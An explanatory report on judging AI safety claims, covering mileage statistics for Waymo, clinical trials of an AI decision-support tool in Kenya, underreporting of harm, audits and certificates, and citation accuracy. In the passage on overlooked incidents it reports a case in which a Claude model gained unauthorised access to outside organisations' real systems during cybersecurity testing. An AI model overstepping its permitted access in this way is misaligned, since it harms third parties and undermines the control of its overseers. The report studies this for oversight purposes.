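One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. A fleet with half the human death rate would still average about 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, and would have only a 22% chance of having none. A company that planned to drive only that minimum distance would therefore probably fail to prove its case.

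Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to this threshold, but the national death rate is the wrong benchmark for them because it includes motorways and rural roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets. A proper test would need a local death rate, which would change the required mileage.

This is why researchers often use more common events, such as airbag deployments, to learn about rare ones. Doing so assumes that a system that reduces the common events also reduces the rare ones, but a system could prevent most minor crashes and still handle badly the unusual situations that kill people. Waymo's low count of serious injuries makes this less likely, since serious injuries are much closer to deaths than minor damage is.

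### Better decisions without measurably better health

Good advice helps only if someone notices it and acts on it. Two studies at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, examined both steps for an AI tool called AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read clinicians' notes during a visit. A red alert warned of a serious problem, and the clinician had to acknowledge the alert but could ignore the advice.

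*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Penda randomly chose which clinicians in each clinic got it. Outside doctors, who knew nothing about the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

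Clinical errors are an intermediate measure, which researchers expect to affect the final outcome. They are common enough to measure quickly, but each link between them and patients' health needs its own evidence. The measurement was also imperfect. When pairs of doctors judged whether a visit contained an error, their agreement scored only 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clinicians with the tool also wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement could be better record-keeping, since a clinician who gave the right advice but didn't write it down would look worse than one who did.

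To measure patient outcomes, Penda phoned people eight days after their visit. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group did not feel better, a difference that chance could easily explain. About 60% of patients had no outcome data, and the study was too small to detect an effect of this size. OpenAI paid for the study, and OpenAI staff were among the authors. Despite these results, iAfrica reported the fall in errors as evidence that AI can improve health outcomes.

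Korom and colleagues also found that a plausible measure of harm can be misleading. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted the medicine. If Penda had counted visits to other clinics as a sign of harm, inappropriate prescribing would have looked safer than appropriate prescribing.

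A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), made patients' health its main outcome. It enrolled 9,691 patients under 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't show that the tool helped patients.

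The raw figures slightly favour the control group, while the adjusted ones favour the tool. This may be because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics with many AI-group patients, the raw comparison will make the tool look worse than it is. Adjusting for this is reasonable, but readers need both sets of figures. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures and explained that it wasn't statistically significant, but a listener could hardly have guessed that the raw failure rate was higher with the tool.

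The intermediate measures improved again. In a review of 2,000 visits, clinicians with the tool had 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. Experts also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. But clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Testing only the advice would have produced the 92% figure but revealed little about how much of the advice reached patients.

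An infant's death in the earlier study shows how serious this gap can be. The infant came to a clinic with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and AI Consult issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because at that stage the alerts didn't appear reliably on the screen.

The trial can't rule out a small benefit, because its results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. One of the researchers told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, roughly 15 times as many as the trial analysed.

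The same lack of precision limits what the trial can establish about safety. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls the tool safe, as does the trial's own summary. But Agweyu and colleagues warn in their discussion that the trial was too small to detect rare, severe harms, and that readers shouldn't treat the absence of a difference as proof of equal safety. It is more accurate to say that the trial found no sign that the tool caused serious harm.

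For the medication assistant, the share of questions that reach a pharmacist is an intermediate measure. The share of people who then take a safe dose is closer to the final outcome. The company should measure both so that, if injuries don't fall, it can use the second figure to see whether people ignored the pharmacist.

### Why few reports can hide many harms

Most companies begin with complaints because these arrive without any effort by the company. Suppose the medication service, now smaller than in the earlier examples, receives 10,000 dangerous-dose questions a year and, with its phone app unprotected, misses 6.2% of them overall. Suppose also that 5% of misses lead to harm and that people report one harm in ten.

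```
10,000 questions × 6.2%  = 620 misses
620 misses × 5%          = 31 harms
31 harms × 1/10          ≈ 3 reports
```

A manager could easily mistake three reports for three injuries. In any one quarter, the company would expect fewer than one report and would have about a 46% chance of receiving none.

How much a year without reports shows depends on how often people report harm when it occurs. If the company closed the gap in the app and the miss rate fell to 0.2%, it would expect 20 misses and 1 harm a year. The table compares the chance of a year without reports with the gap open and with it closed.

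| Share of harms that people report | Chance of a silent year with the gap | Chance of a silent year without it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4.5% | 90% | 20 |
| 1 in 100 | 73% | 99% | 1.35 |

If people report one in ten cases of harm, a year without reports is strong evidence that the gap has closed, but if they report only one in a hundred, it is almost worthless as evidence. The company therefore needs some idea of the reporting rate before it can interpret the lack of reports. The rate is likely to be low, because people may not connect an injury with advice they read two days earlier, and those who die can't report it. Even though road crashes leave obvious damage, about a third of those that cause injury go unreported to the police.

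To estimate the reporting rate, the company could phone a random sample of people who asked about dangerous doses and check how many of the injuries it finds were already in its complaints file. The estimate will be rough at first. If the company finds 10 injuries and 1 was already in the file, the 95% interval for the reporting rate is about 0.3% to 45%.

AI developers can also overlook incidents in their own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems. Anthropic found them by reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests. The review covered more than 141,000 records, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Such a review can find harm that nobody has complained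 about. The medication company could likewise search its conversation records for people who return to say they feel ill after taking a dose.

### Planning a comparison before launch

Even with a complete count of injuries, the company still needs a comparison group, which is much easier to arrange before everyone has access.

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) treats measuring real-world effects as separate from testing a system against technical benchmarks. It recommends considering randomised designs first, which it says are easier in digital services because the provider controls who gets access and when. It would be wrong to switch off a safeguard for half the users, but if the company can't serve everyone at once, it could draw lots to decide who gets the assistant in March and who gets it in September, then compare injuries in the two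 groups over the summer. It should phone both groups equally often, or it would find more injuries in whichever group it called more.

If randomisation isn't possible, the company could introduce the assistant in some regions first and compare changes over time. Suppose wrong-dose injuries fall from 50 to 42 per 100,000 people in regions with the assistant, and from 48 to 45 in regions without it. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole fall of 8 to the assistant. Difference-in-differences subtracts the fall of 3 in the other regions, leaving an estimated reduction of 5 per 100,000. This method assumes that injuries would have fallen by the same amount in both sets of regions if neither had the assistant.

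The company should also calculate whether its study can detect the effect it hopes for. If harm follows 0.62% of dangerous-dose questions without the assistant and 0.31% with it, a trial needs about 7,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the assistant reduced harm by only a tenth, the trial would need about 240,000 people in each group.

### What a company may claim before it has outcome data

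On launch day, the medication company has no outcome evidence. It can report its test result, give its reasons for expecting similar performance in use, and state which parts of the service have a working safeguard. It can also predict that the assistant will reduce injuries, provided it presents this as a prediction. It cannot claim that users are unharmed or that the assistant prevents injuries.

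Simulations can strengthen a prediction about safety, but they don't measure what happens in real use. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. This gives a reason to expect fewer deaths, but the results depend on how well the simulation represents real roads and the behaviour of other drivers.

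The company can claim more as data arrive. If it follows up 600 people who asked about dangerous doses and none has needed hospital treatment, it can say that the rate is probably below 0.5%, or 3 in 600. This estimate holds only if the company reaches nearly everyone it tries to contact. If it phoned 1,500 people and 600 answered, some of the other 900 might have missed the call because they were in hospital.

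| Stage | What the company may claim | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The safeguard passed the test, and there are stated reasons to expect less harm | Any count of harm in use |
| After launch, with complaints only | The company has received this many reports from this many questions | The number of harms that nobody reported |
| After follow-up of nearly all users | Harm follows no more than this share of questions | The rate among similar people without the assistant |
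| After a fair comparison | Users suffered more, less or about as much harm as similar people without the assistant | Evidence that later versions will do as well |

Before launch, the company should also decide what result would make it suspend the service. Once the gap in the app is closed, the company expects about 1 harm in 10,000 dangerous-dose questions. If that estimate is right, 4 or more harms would happen in only about 2% of years, so a fourth confirmed injury within a year would be a reasonable point to stop and investigate.

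## Establishing who checked the evidence and what a certificate covers

The medication company wrote the 2,000 prompts, scored the answers, kept the logs and phoned the users. A hospital deciding whether to recommend the assistant would want to know whether anyone else has checked this work. The company might reply that its AI is "independently certified", but the certifier could have examined the safeguard, the company's paperwork or a different product.

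### From internal tests to accreditation

ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for assessing products and organisations, distinguishes assessors by their interest in the result. The provider carries out a first-party assessment. A customer, or someone else with an interest in using the product, carries out a second-party assessment, as the hospital would if it tested the assistant itself. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product.

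| Act | In the example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | The company runs its 2,000 prompts | A result from the party with the most to gain |
| Supplier's declaration | The company signs a statement that safeguard 2.3 meets its specification | Someone answerable for the claim, but no new evidence |
| Outside testing under contract | The company pays a laboratory to run the prompts again | A check on the result, within the limits of the contract |
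| Peer review | Experts read the company's paper before a journal publishes it | A check on the method and reasoning, usually without a new test |
| Assurance opinion | An accounting firm examines the company's statement that the safeguard ran all summer | A professional opinion on that statement |
| Certification | A certification body confirms that the company meets a published standard | A third party's formal statement about a named object |
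| Accreditation | A national body recognises the certification body as competent | Confidence in the certifier, but no information about the assistant |

Even firms that sell these services confuse certification with accreditation. PwC Canada (2026) announced "accreditation services" for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and then described them as certification. In April 2026 the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredited an American accounting firm to certify organisations against the same standard, according to the firm's own announcement (Aprio, 2026). ANAB had judged the firm's competence, consistency and impartiality, not anyone's AI. If the medication company gets a certificate from an accredited body, the company is certified but not accredited.

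"Peer review" can also mean accounting firms reviewing one another's audit work. The Journal of Accountancy reports that AICPA has issued guidance to help these reviewers identify risks in SOC 2 work.

Outside testers can do different jobs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced AI, uses the term "confirmation" for checking a developer's own work, for example by running the 2,000 prompts again. In a robustness assessment, the testers choose their own methods, so they might write conversations in which the dose becomes clear only after several messages. Testers can also supplement the developer's staff or expertise, which the Forum describes as less about evaluating safety claims. If a laboratory wrote 500 extra prompts for the medication company, the company could truthfully say outside experts worked on its safety tests, even though nobody outside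 had judged the safeguard.

Reviewers who examine only the design of a test can't catch mistakes made while running it. Reviewers who examine the whole safety argument usually work from documents, and the Forum points out that these describe the intended design rather than the system in operation.

### Why the source affects reliability

ISA 500, the international auditing standard on evidence, treats evidence as generally more reliable when it comes from an independent source outside the company. People inside the company have more to gain from a favourable result and more opportunity to influence it. Suppose the medication company's rota shows a pharmacist on duty every weekend. Invoices from the agency that supplies the pharmacists would be better evidence, because the agency has no reason to bill for fewer hours than the pharmacists worked, and the company has a reason to dispute any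 extra hours.

The standard treats this as a general rule with exceptions. An outside source may know too little about the subject, and an expert the company hired may not be objective. A laboratory with no experience of medicines could repeat all 2,000 prompts correctly without noticing that none of them mentions skin patches.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial accounts, distinguishes two levels of assurance, which require different amounts of work. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and states the conclusion positively, as in "in our opinion, the company's statement is correct in all material respects." For limited assurance, the auditor does less and states the conclusion negatively, as in "nothing has come to our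 attention that makes us believe the statement is materially wrong."

The difference can be large, though the wording is easy to overlook. Suppose a limited review would find a serious fault in the safeguard 40% of the time and a fuller audit 90% of the time. These percentages are invented, since ISAE 3000 sets none. Assume also that neither raises false alarms and that the hospital begins with a 50% belief that there is no serious fault.

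```
After a clean limited review:  0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 63%
After a clean fuller audit:    0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91%
```

Both auditors would have reported that they found no problem. Reasonable assurance is still not a guarantee, though the public often takes it for one. Accountants use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what people believe an audit promises and what auditors undertake to do.

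### Seven questions to ask about a certificate

A reader can learn most of what matters about a certificate by asking what it covers, which requirements it was assessed against, who assessed it, what they could see, who paid, how long it is valid, and what level of assurance it provides. The answers differ greatly between three examples.

Fieldguide (2026), whose AI agents help accountants carry out audits, holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* explains how companies obtain one. EVMagz reported that the German certification company TÜV SÜD carried out two audits at Waymo. The most recent of these assessments is a certification for AI systems and agents that AICPA announced with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) on 19 October 2026. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*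 (2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from such systems. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as combining SOC 2 with AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* describes the AIUC-1 process, which is already in use, as do announcements by two of its audit firms, Schellman (2026) and Sensiba (2026).

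| Question | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | TÜV SÜD's audits of Waymo | AIUC-1 certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A company's system for managing AI | Waymo's programme for producing safety cases, and its remote assistance | A particular AI agent or product |
| Requirements | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO 15026-2 and an industry consortium's best practices | AIUC-1, to which the new offering adds SOC 2 |
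| Assessor | An accredited certification body | TÜV SÜD | AIUC runs the tests and issues the certificate; an audit firm reviews other evidence |
| Access | Documents and design, then evidence of operation | Policies, management and practices, with a site visit for remote assistance | Production code, configuration and logs |
| Payer | Usually the company seeking the certificate | EVMagz names none, so a reader should ask | Usually the company seeking the certificate |
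| Period | Three years, with an audit every year | A review over several months, with no stated expiry | 12 months, with new tests at least every three months |
| Level of assurance | Meets the standard or doesn't | Meets the standards or doesn't | Meets the standard or doesn't |

None of the three results uses the terms "limited" or "reasonable", so a reader has to judge the strength of each from the other answers.

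#### ISO/IEC 42001: a management system

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that a company has assigned responsibility for its AI, assesses the risks and corrects problems. It gives no error rate for any model. Two companies could both hold the certificate even if one company's model misses 0.2% of dangerous-dose questions and the other's misses 5%.

The medication company might earn the certificate by showing that it keeps a list of its interfaces, reviews the list every year and records each fault it finds. The older phone app could still be missing from the list until the next review, leaving its users with no safeguard even though the certificate was valid. PwC Canada's claim that its certification lets organisations "prove their AI is trustworthy" therefore goes too far. The certificate is evidence of good management habits, which make a company more likely to find the gap, but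 it is not evidence about the assistant's answers.

#### TÜV SÜD and Waymo: a process

TÜV SÜD examined how Waymo develops and maintains its safety cases, and confirmed that the programme complies with the two sets of requirements in the table. The auditors didn't measure how often Waymo's taxis crash, so the audit doesn't prove that the taxis are safer than human drivers. The crash record is much better evidence for that claim.

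The audit is more useful for judging new versions of the software, which Waymo approves based on a safety case before they have a crash record. An outside check on how Waymo prepares safety cases gives some reason to trust the next one. It would give more reason if TÜV SÜD had also published which parts of the programme it found weakest.

#### AIUC-1: a product, and a certifier with several roles

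AIUC-1 is closer to what the hospital wants, because it concerns a particular product and includes tests of its behaviour. The tests use thousands of hostile or difficult scenarios, and auditors can look at the live system's code and logs. But the hospital would still have to ask whether any scenario involved a dangerous dose.

A large number of tests can also give only limited evidence about each kind of problem. KPMG's aIQ Capture platform went through more than 900 tests, which KPMG said revealed no critical or major vulnerabilities, according to CFO Dive. If 900 independent tests had all succeeded, with 180 for each of five kinds of problem, the failure rate for any one kind could still be as high as about 3/180, or 1.7%.

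AIUC has an unusual number of roles. It created the standard, accredits the audit firms, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and offers insurance for AI agents. It also helps applicants find and fix gaps before testing, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). For ISO/IEC 42001, separate organisations do these jobs. ANAB accredits a certifier, which assesses the company against a standard that neither ANAB nor the certifier owns.

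Combining the roles creates a conflict of interest, because AIUC judges whether applicants succeed and gains customers when they do. The separate audit firm is a partial safeguard, and Schellman states that it acts only as an assessor and never as a consultant. Insurance may also help, because an insurer that certifies a dangerous agent and covers its losses pays for its own mistake, but only to the extent that it keeps the risk instead of passing it to another insurer.

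Companies can claim more for the certificate than AIUC says an assessment supports. Fieldguide announced that the certification "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely". But AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, recommends that a conclusion about a high-risk system state the exact configuration, the limitations, the remaining risks and the changes that would require a new assessment. It says the institution using the system, not the assessor, should then decide whether the risk is acceptable. It adds that assessing only the underlying model can't establish whether the finished product is properly controlled. The hospital should ask the medication company for a conclusion with this much detail.

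A reviewer should also check which edition of the requirements the assessor used. For example, AICPA has proposed new SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

### The four AI Assurance Levels

A certificate that only states whether a system meets a standard doesn't show how thoroughly the assessor checked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most capable models. At higher levels, auditors get more access and have to take less on trust. Several of the authors work at organisations that assess AI, including AIUC, METR and Apollo Research, so they have both experience of auditing and a stake in its growth.

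| Level | What auditors see | What they take on trust | Rough time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Most of the company's statements, including that staff do what the documents describe | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the inner workings of several systems; samples of logs; incident records; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't deceiving them | Months; $1 million or more |
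| AAL-3, high | All models, training data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years; several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Also the hardware, through tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | That nobody has an evasion technique unknown to the people who designed the checks | Continuous; several million dollars a year |

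A typical AAL-1 conclusion is that auditors found no evidence of a certain dangerous ability during three weeks of testing. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. At AAL-2, auditors can repeat some of the company's tests and check that it followed its rules for releasing a model. They also confirm that the model they examined is the one in public use, which would have mattered for the leaderboard version of Llama 4.

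The top two levels address deliberate deception, and the technology falls short of what they require. To rule out a secret training run, auditors have to account for all of a company's computing power, which Brundage and colleagues describe as technically difficult. Auditors also need full access to models worth billions of dollars to a thief. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have taken part in trials of a tool that lets an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but only on small systems outside normal use.

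AAL-4 would require chips that can prove what they have run, and auditors would destroy a sample of chips to look for tampering. It would also need several independent teams and probably government involvement. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 to be very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought that with heavy investment AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but called both dates uncertain.

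They want audits to cover whole companies because an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. Auditors may pick the safest product, or the settings may change after the audit. Safe components may be dangerous in combination, and a company with a secure public service may guard its models badly. The medication company could run into the first problem if auditors examined only its web app. They would find a working safeguard there, while users of the older phone app had none.

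The levels don't transfer directly to the medication company, because it uses another company's model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. The hospital can still apply their most useful idea by asking every assessor to list what they accepted without checking.

### What the law requires

For most uses on its high-risk list, the EU AI Act allows the provider to check its own system and documents against the Act and sign a declaration. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless the provider has fully applied recognised standards. AI in a product that already needs outside assessment, as many medical devices do, goes through the procedure for that product. The medication assistant could be in this group if European regulators treat it as a medical device.

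These duties begin in December 2027 for the listed uses and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. After that, a CE mark on an AI system may be based entirely on the provider's own declaration. A buyer can tell whether a notified body took part in the assessment because, if one did, its identification number follows the mark.

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires the largest AI developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). SB 315 is the first American state law to require this. The requirement wouldn't apply to a small company like the maker of the medication assistant, though it might apply to the supplier of its model.

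### The Delve allegations

All seven answers on a certificate can look satisfactory and still be false. Delve is an American start-up that helps companies prepare for audits. In March 2026 an anonymous writer who described working for one of its customers accused it of faking those audits. deepdelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleges that the company produced near-identical SOC 2 reports for its customers, wrote the auditors' conclusions before any independent review, and used audit firms that approved the reports without checking them. The article also alleges that customers could adopt ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place. According to deepdelver, the reports came to light through a spreadsheet that Delve had left public.

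According to deepdelver, Delve denied the accusations when customers asked about them and blamed jealous competitors. A spring 2026 legal commentary on Mondaq reports that Delve disputed parts of the claims and that the situation was still unfolding. Besides looking into allegations about a compliance vendor, the AICPA has drawn attention in its Journal of Accountancy to the ethical risks of working with companies that sell audit tools. None of this establishes that Delve did what the article describes.

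The allegations differ in how easily outsiders can check them. Similar wording proves little, because honest auditors use templates too. Identical test results for companies with different systems would be much harder to explain without misconduct. Dates would be stronger evidence still, because if an auditor's report covers the medication safeguard from March to August, a conclusion written in February can't be based on tests from that period. The hospital can ask the auditor, without going through the company, when the tests took place and who wrote the conclusions.

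A low price can also be a warning. deepdelver describes an offer that fell from $15,000 to $6,000 and grew to include a second certification and 200 hours of security testing. If the whole $6,000 had gone to the security testers, they would have earned $30 an hour, and nothing would have been left for either audit. A customer offered these terms should ask how many hours the auditor will spend, though discounts aren't evidence of fraud.

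### Is an outside audit worth the money?

The main argument for outside assessment is that companies judge their own products under pressure to sell them. Outsiders also notice different things. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems in AI models that developers then fixed before release. They cite Boeing's 737 MAX as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

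But the company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard, where auditors failed to stop major frauds, as examples of the risk when auditors depend on a few large clients. A company can also look for a favourable auditor. Suppose each audit has a 10% chance of missing a serious fault. If the auditors' errors are unrelated, a company that hires three auditors separately and publishes only a clean report has about a 27% chance of obtaining one (1 − 0.9³), while readers of that report would think the chance was 10%.

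Limited access also weakens audits, even when the auditor is honest. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators of advanced AI had only the access ordinary users had, and developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of deeper assessments. An auditor may therefore report no problems because they saw too little to find any.

Some of these problems have partial remedies. A company can announce an audit before it begins and commit to publishing the result, which makes it harder to hide an unfavourable one. Auditors can disclose what share of their income comes from the company. Customers can also commission an audit together. AIUC's response notes that the Financial Stability Board discusses pooled audits for banks, and several hospitals could likewise choose their own auditor and share the cost.

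Cost matters most to small companies, which may be able to afford only one assessment. Their choice of assessment should depend on which faults are most likely and most serious. The table shows how four assessments would deal with faults from the medication example.

| Fault | ISO/IEC 42001 audit | Laboratory repeats the 2,000 prompts | Laboratory writes its own prompts | Auditor tests every live interface |
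|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompts leave out skin patches | Unlikely to find it | Would miss it | Likely to find it | Would find it only by asking about patches |
| The older phone app has no safeguard | Might find it | Would miss it | Would miss it | Would find it |
| Pharmacists reply too late at weekends | Might find it | Would miss it | Would miss it | Would find it by testing at weekends |
| People ignore the pharmacist's advice | Would miss it | Would miss it | Would miss it | Would miss it |

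Repeating the company's test is probably the cheapest option and would look impressive on the website, but it would find none of these faults. The company should first pay for testing every live interface, because the older app accounts for nearly all the dangerous-dose questions that the service misses. Finding the last fault requires contacting the people who used the assistant. If the company is already phoning them, it could ask an outside research team to make a random share of the calls and compare the answers.

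## Using citations without borrowing authority they do not give

Citing published research costs much less than an outside audit, and it can make an assurance case look independently supported. The medication company might cite a toxicology handbook, a statistics textbook, a national safety standard and a hospital trial, although none of these sources evaluates its assistant.

### What a citation can support

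A citation can support a general premise, such as the claim that liver damage from paracetamol may take days to appear. It can justify a method, such as the formula for a confidence interval. It can also identify a requirement, such as the duty under DCB0129 to appoint a clinical safety officer.

A citation can't show that the company's assistant has a particular property, that the company applied a method correctly, or that the cited authors endorse the result. For example, citing DCB0129 supports the claim that the company needs a safety officer, but not that it has one.

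In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby allow an argument to refer to a published theory without reproducing it, which keeps the case short and leaves the details to specialists. But the case must justify that the theory is credible, that it suits the system, and that the developers applied it properly. A theory's authors, reviewers and earlier uses can help to show that it is credible. The other two points depend on the system, so the company has to supply that evidence itself.

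Bloomfield and Rushby adapt Holloway's example of a teenager who asks his father whether a friend, Tim, may drive him to a game. Specialists could develop a theory of which young men drive safely, based on factors such as their accident records and reputations. The father could cite the theory instead of studying road statistics, but he would still have to find out whether Tim had been in an accident.

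A theory may also have preconditions. The textbook formula behind the company's upper limit of 0.5% assumes independent prompts, but the company's paraphrases aren't independent, so the company could cite the textbook accurately and still report the wrong limit.

### Four checks on a citation

Suppose the company's case includes the sentence "A hospital trial proves that our assistant reduces harm." In this invented trial, 600 patients leaving hospital received a different company's assistant, and nurses checked every answer before the patient saw it. Another 600 received a leaflet. Within 30 days, 60 patients with the assistant and 84 with the leaflet had taken a wrong dose.

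A reviewer should ask four questions about the citation:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it contain what the company attributes to it?
3. Does it apply to this system and setting?
4. Is it strong enough for the sentence that cites it?

To confirm that the trial exists, the reviewer should find it in the journal's archive and check the title, authors and year against the citation. A working link isn't enough, because it may lead to a different paper. The reviewer should also check whether the journal has retracted the cited paper.

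This trial exists, but it counted wrong doses, and many wrong doses injure nobody. The company should write "wrong doses" instead of "harm". The reviewer has to read the trial's results to catch this mistake, since a press release or a later review article might contain it too.

The corrected sentence still names the wrong product. Nurses checked every answer in the trial, while the company's pharmacists see only the questions that its safeguard forwards. The company's assistant might help in the same way if patients benefited from getting answers quickly, but it might not help at all if they benefited because nurses corrected bad answers. The trial can't separate these explanations, because every patient with the assistant also had the nurses.

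The word "proves" is also too strong. Patients with the assistant were 29% less likely to take a wrong dose, but the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 48%, so the benefit could have been very small.

After these checks, the company could write: "In one hospital trial of a different assistant, whose answers were checked by nurses, patients took fewer wrong doses. We do not yet know whether ours has a similar effect." The trial can still help the company plan a study of its own assistant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong doses from 14% to 10%, the company would need about 1,000 people in each group.

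### Describing the relation to a standard

Companies also cite standards, often in phrases that suggest more checking than anyone has done. An assurance case can avoid this by giving four common phrases fixed meanings.

| Phrase | Meaning | Proof the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Informed by | The developers used ideas from the standard | A record of which parts they used, and for which decisions |
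| Aligned with | The company has compared its practice with every requirement and believes the two correspond | A list of the requirements in a named edition, with the evidence for each and any gaps |
| Assessed against | Someone has checked a named object against the requirements | A report giving the assessor, scope, edition, date and result |
| Certified to | A third party has formally stated that a named object meets the requirements | A current certificate that readers can verify with the body that issued it |

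A company can truthfully say it was "assessed against" a standard even if it failed, so the same sentence should give the result and name the assessor. "Aligned with" is harmless if the list of requirements comes with it. If a medication company meets 37 of a standard's 40 requirements, a reviewer mainly needs to know about the other 3.

Bloomfield and Rushby present such a list in an example about a drone. Their table lists every objective in the relevant standard and links each one to the part of the case that satisfies it. Any unmet objective enters the case as a defeater, a specific doubt that would break a step of the argument if it were true. The claim cannot count as true while a defeater remains.

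### How often citations misreport their sources

Writers misreport their sources often enough to justify the tedious work of checking each source's content. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that compared statements in medical publications with their cited sources. The studies covered about 32,000 quotations, which here means any statements attributed to a source, whether verbatim or not.

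An estimated 16.9% of quotations were wrong (95% interval 14.1% to 20.0%). In 8.0% of quotations (6.4% to 10.0%), the error was major, meaning the source did not support the statement at all. In one example, authors made a strong claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the condition. A typical minor error was a reference to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Many of the studies also counted it as an error to cite a review article for another study's finding.

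Error rates varied widely between studies, and Baethge and Jergas calculated that a new study could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. They found no improvement since the 1980s.

Their previous review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015), had put the total at 25.4%. Papers often cite the same reference several times, so an error rate per reference is higher than a rate per quotation. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the 2015 figure per quotation, partly by estimating the number of quotations in studies that hadn't reported it, the total fell to 17.0%, so the newer review's lower figure doesn't mean that authors have become more careful. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* found that earlier reviews had often divided the number of errors by the number of references and wrongly reported the ratio as a percentage. It divided by the number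 of quotations throughout and estimated an error rate of 14.5%.

If an assurance case had the same rate of major errors as these medical papers, 20 citations would contain 1.6 on average. The chance of at least one would be about 81% if the errors were independent. The rate in assurance cases may be different, since the evidence comes from medicine and mostly from peer-reviewed articles.

### How a hypothesis became a fact

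Accurate citations can also mislead if authors cite only the studies that agree with them. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced a claim about inclusion body myositis, a disease that weakens muscles. The claim was that patients' muscles produce β amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein damages the muscles. Greenberg mapped the 675 citations among 242 papers that discussed the claim.

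Ten of the papers contained the most important experimental data. Four, all from the same laboratory, supported the claim, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to these ten. Three of the neglected papers, from independent laboratories, reported on a total of 35 patients. Muscle samples showed no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other 7, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres.

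Greenberg found that 95% of the citation chains supporting the claim passed through four review articles by a single research group. These reviews added no data on whether the claim was true.

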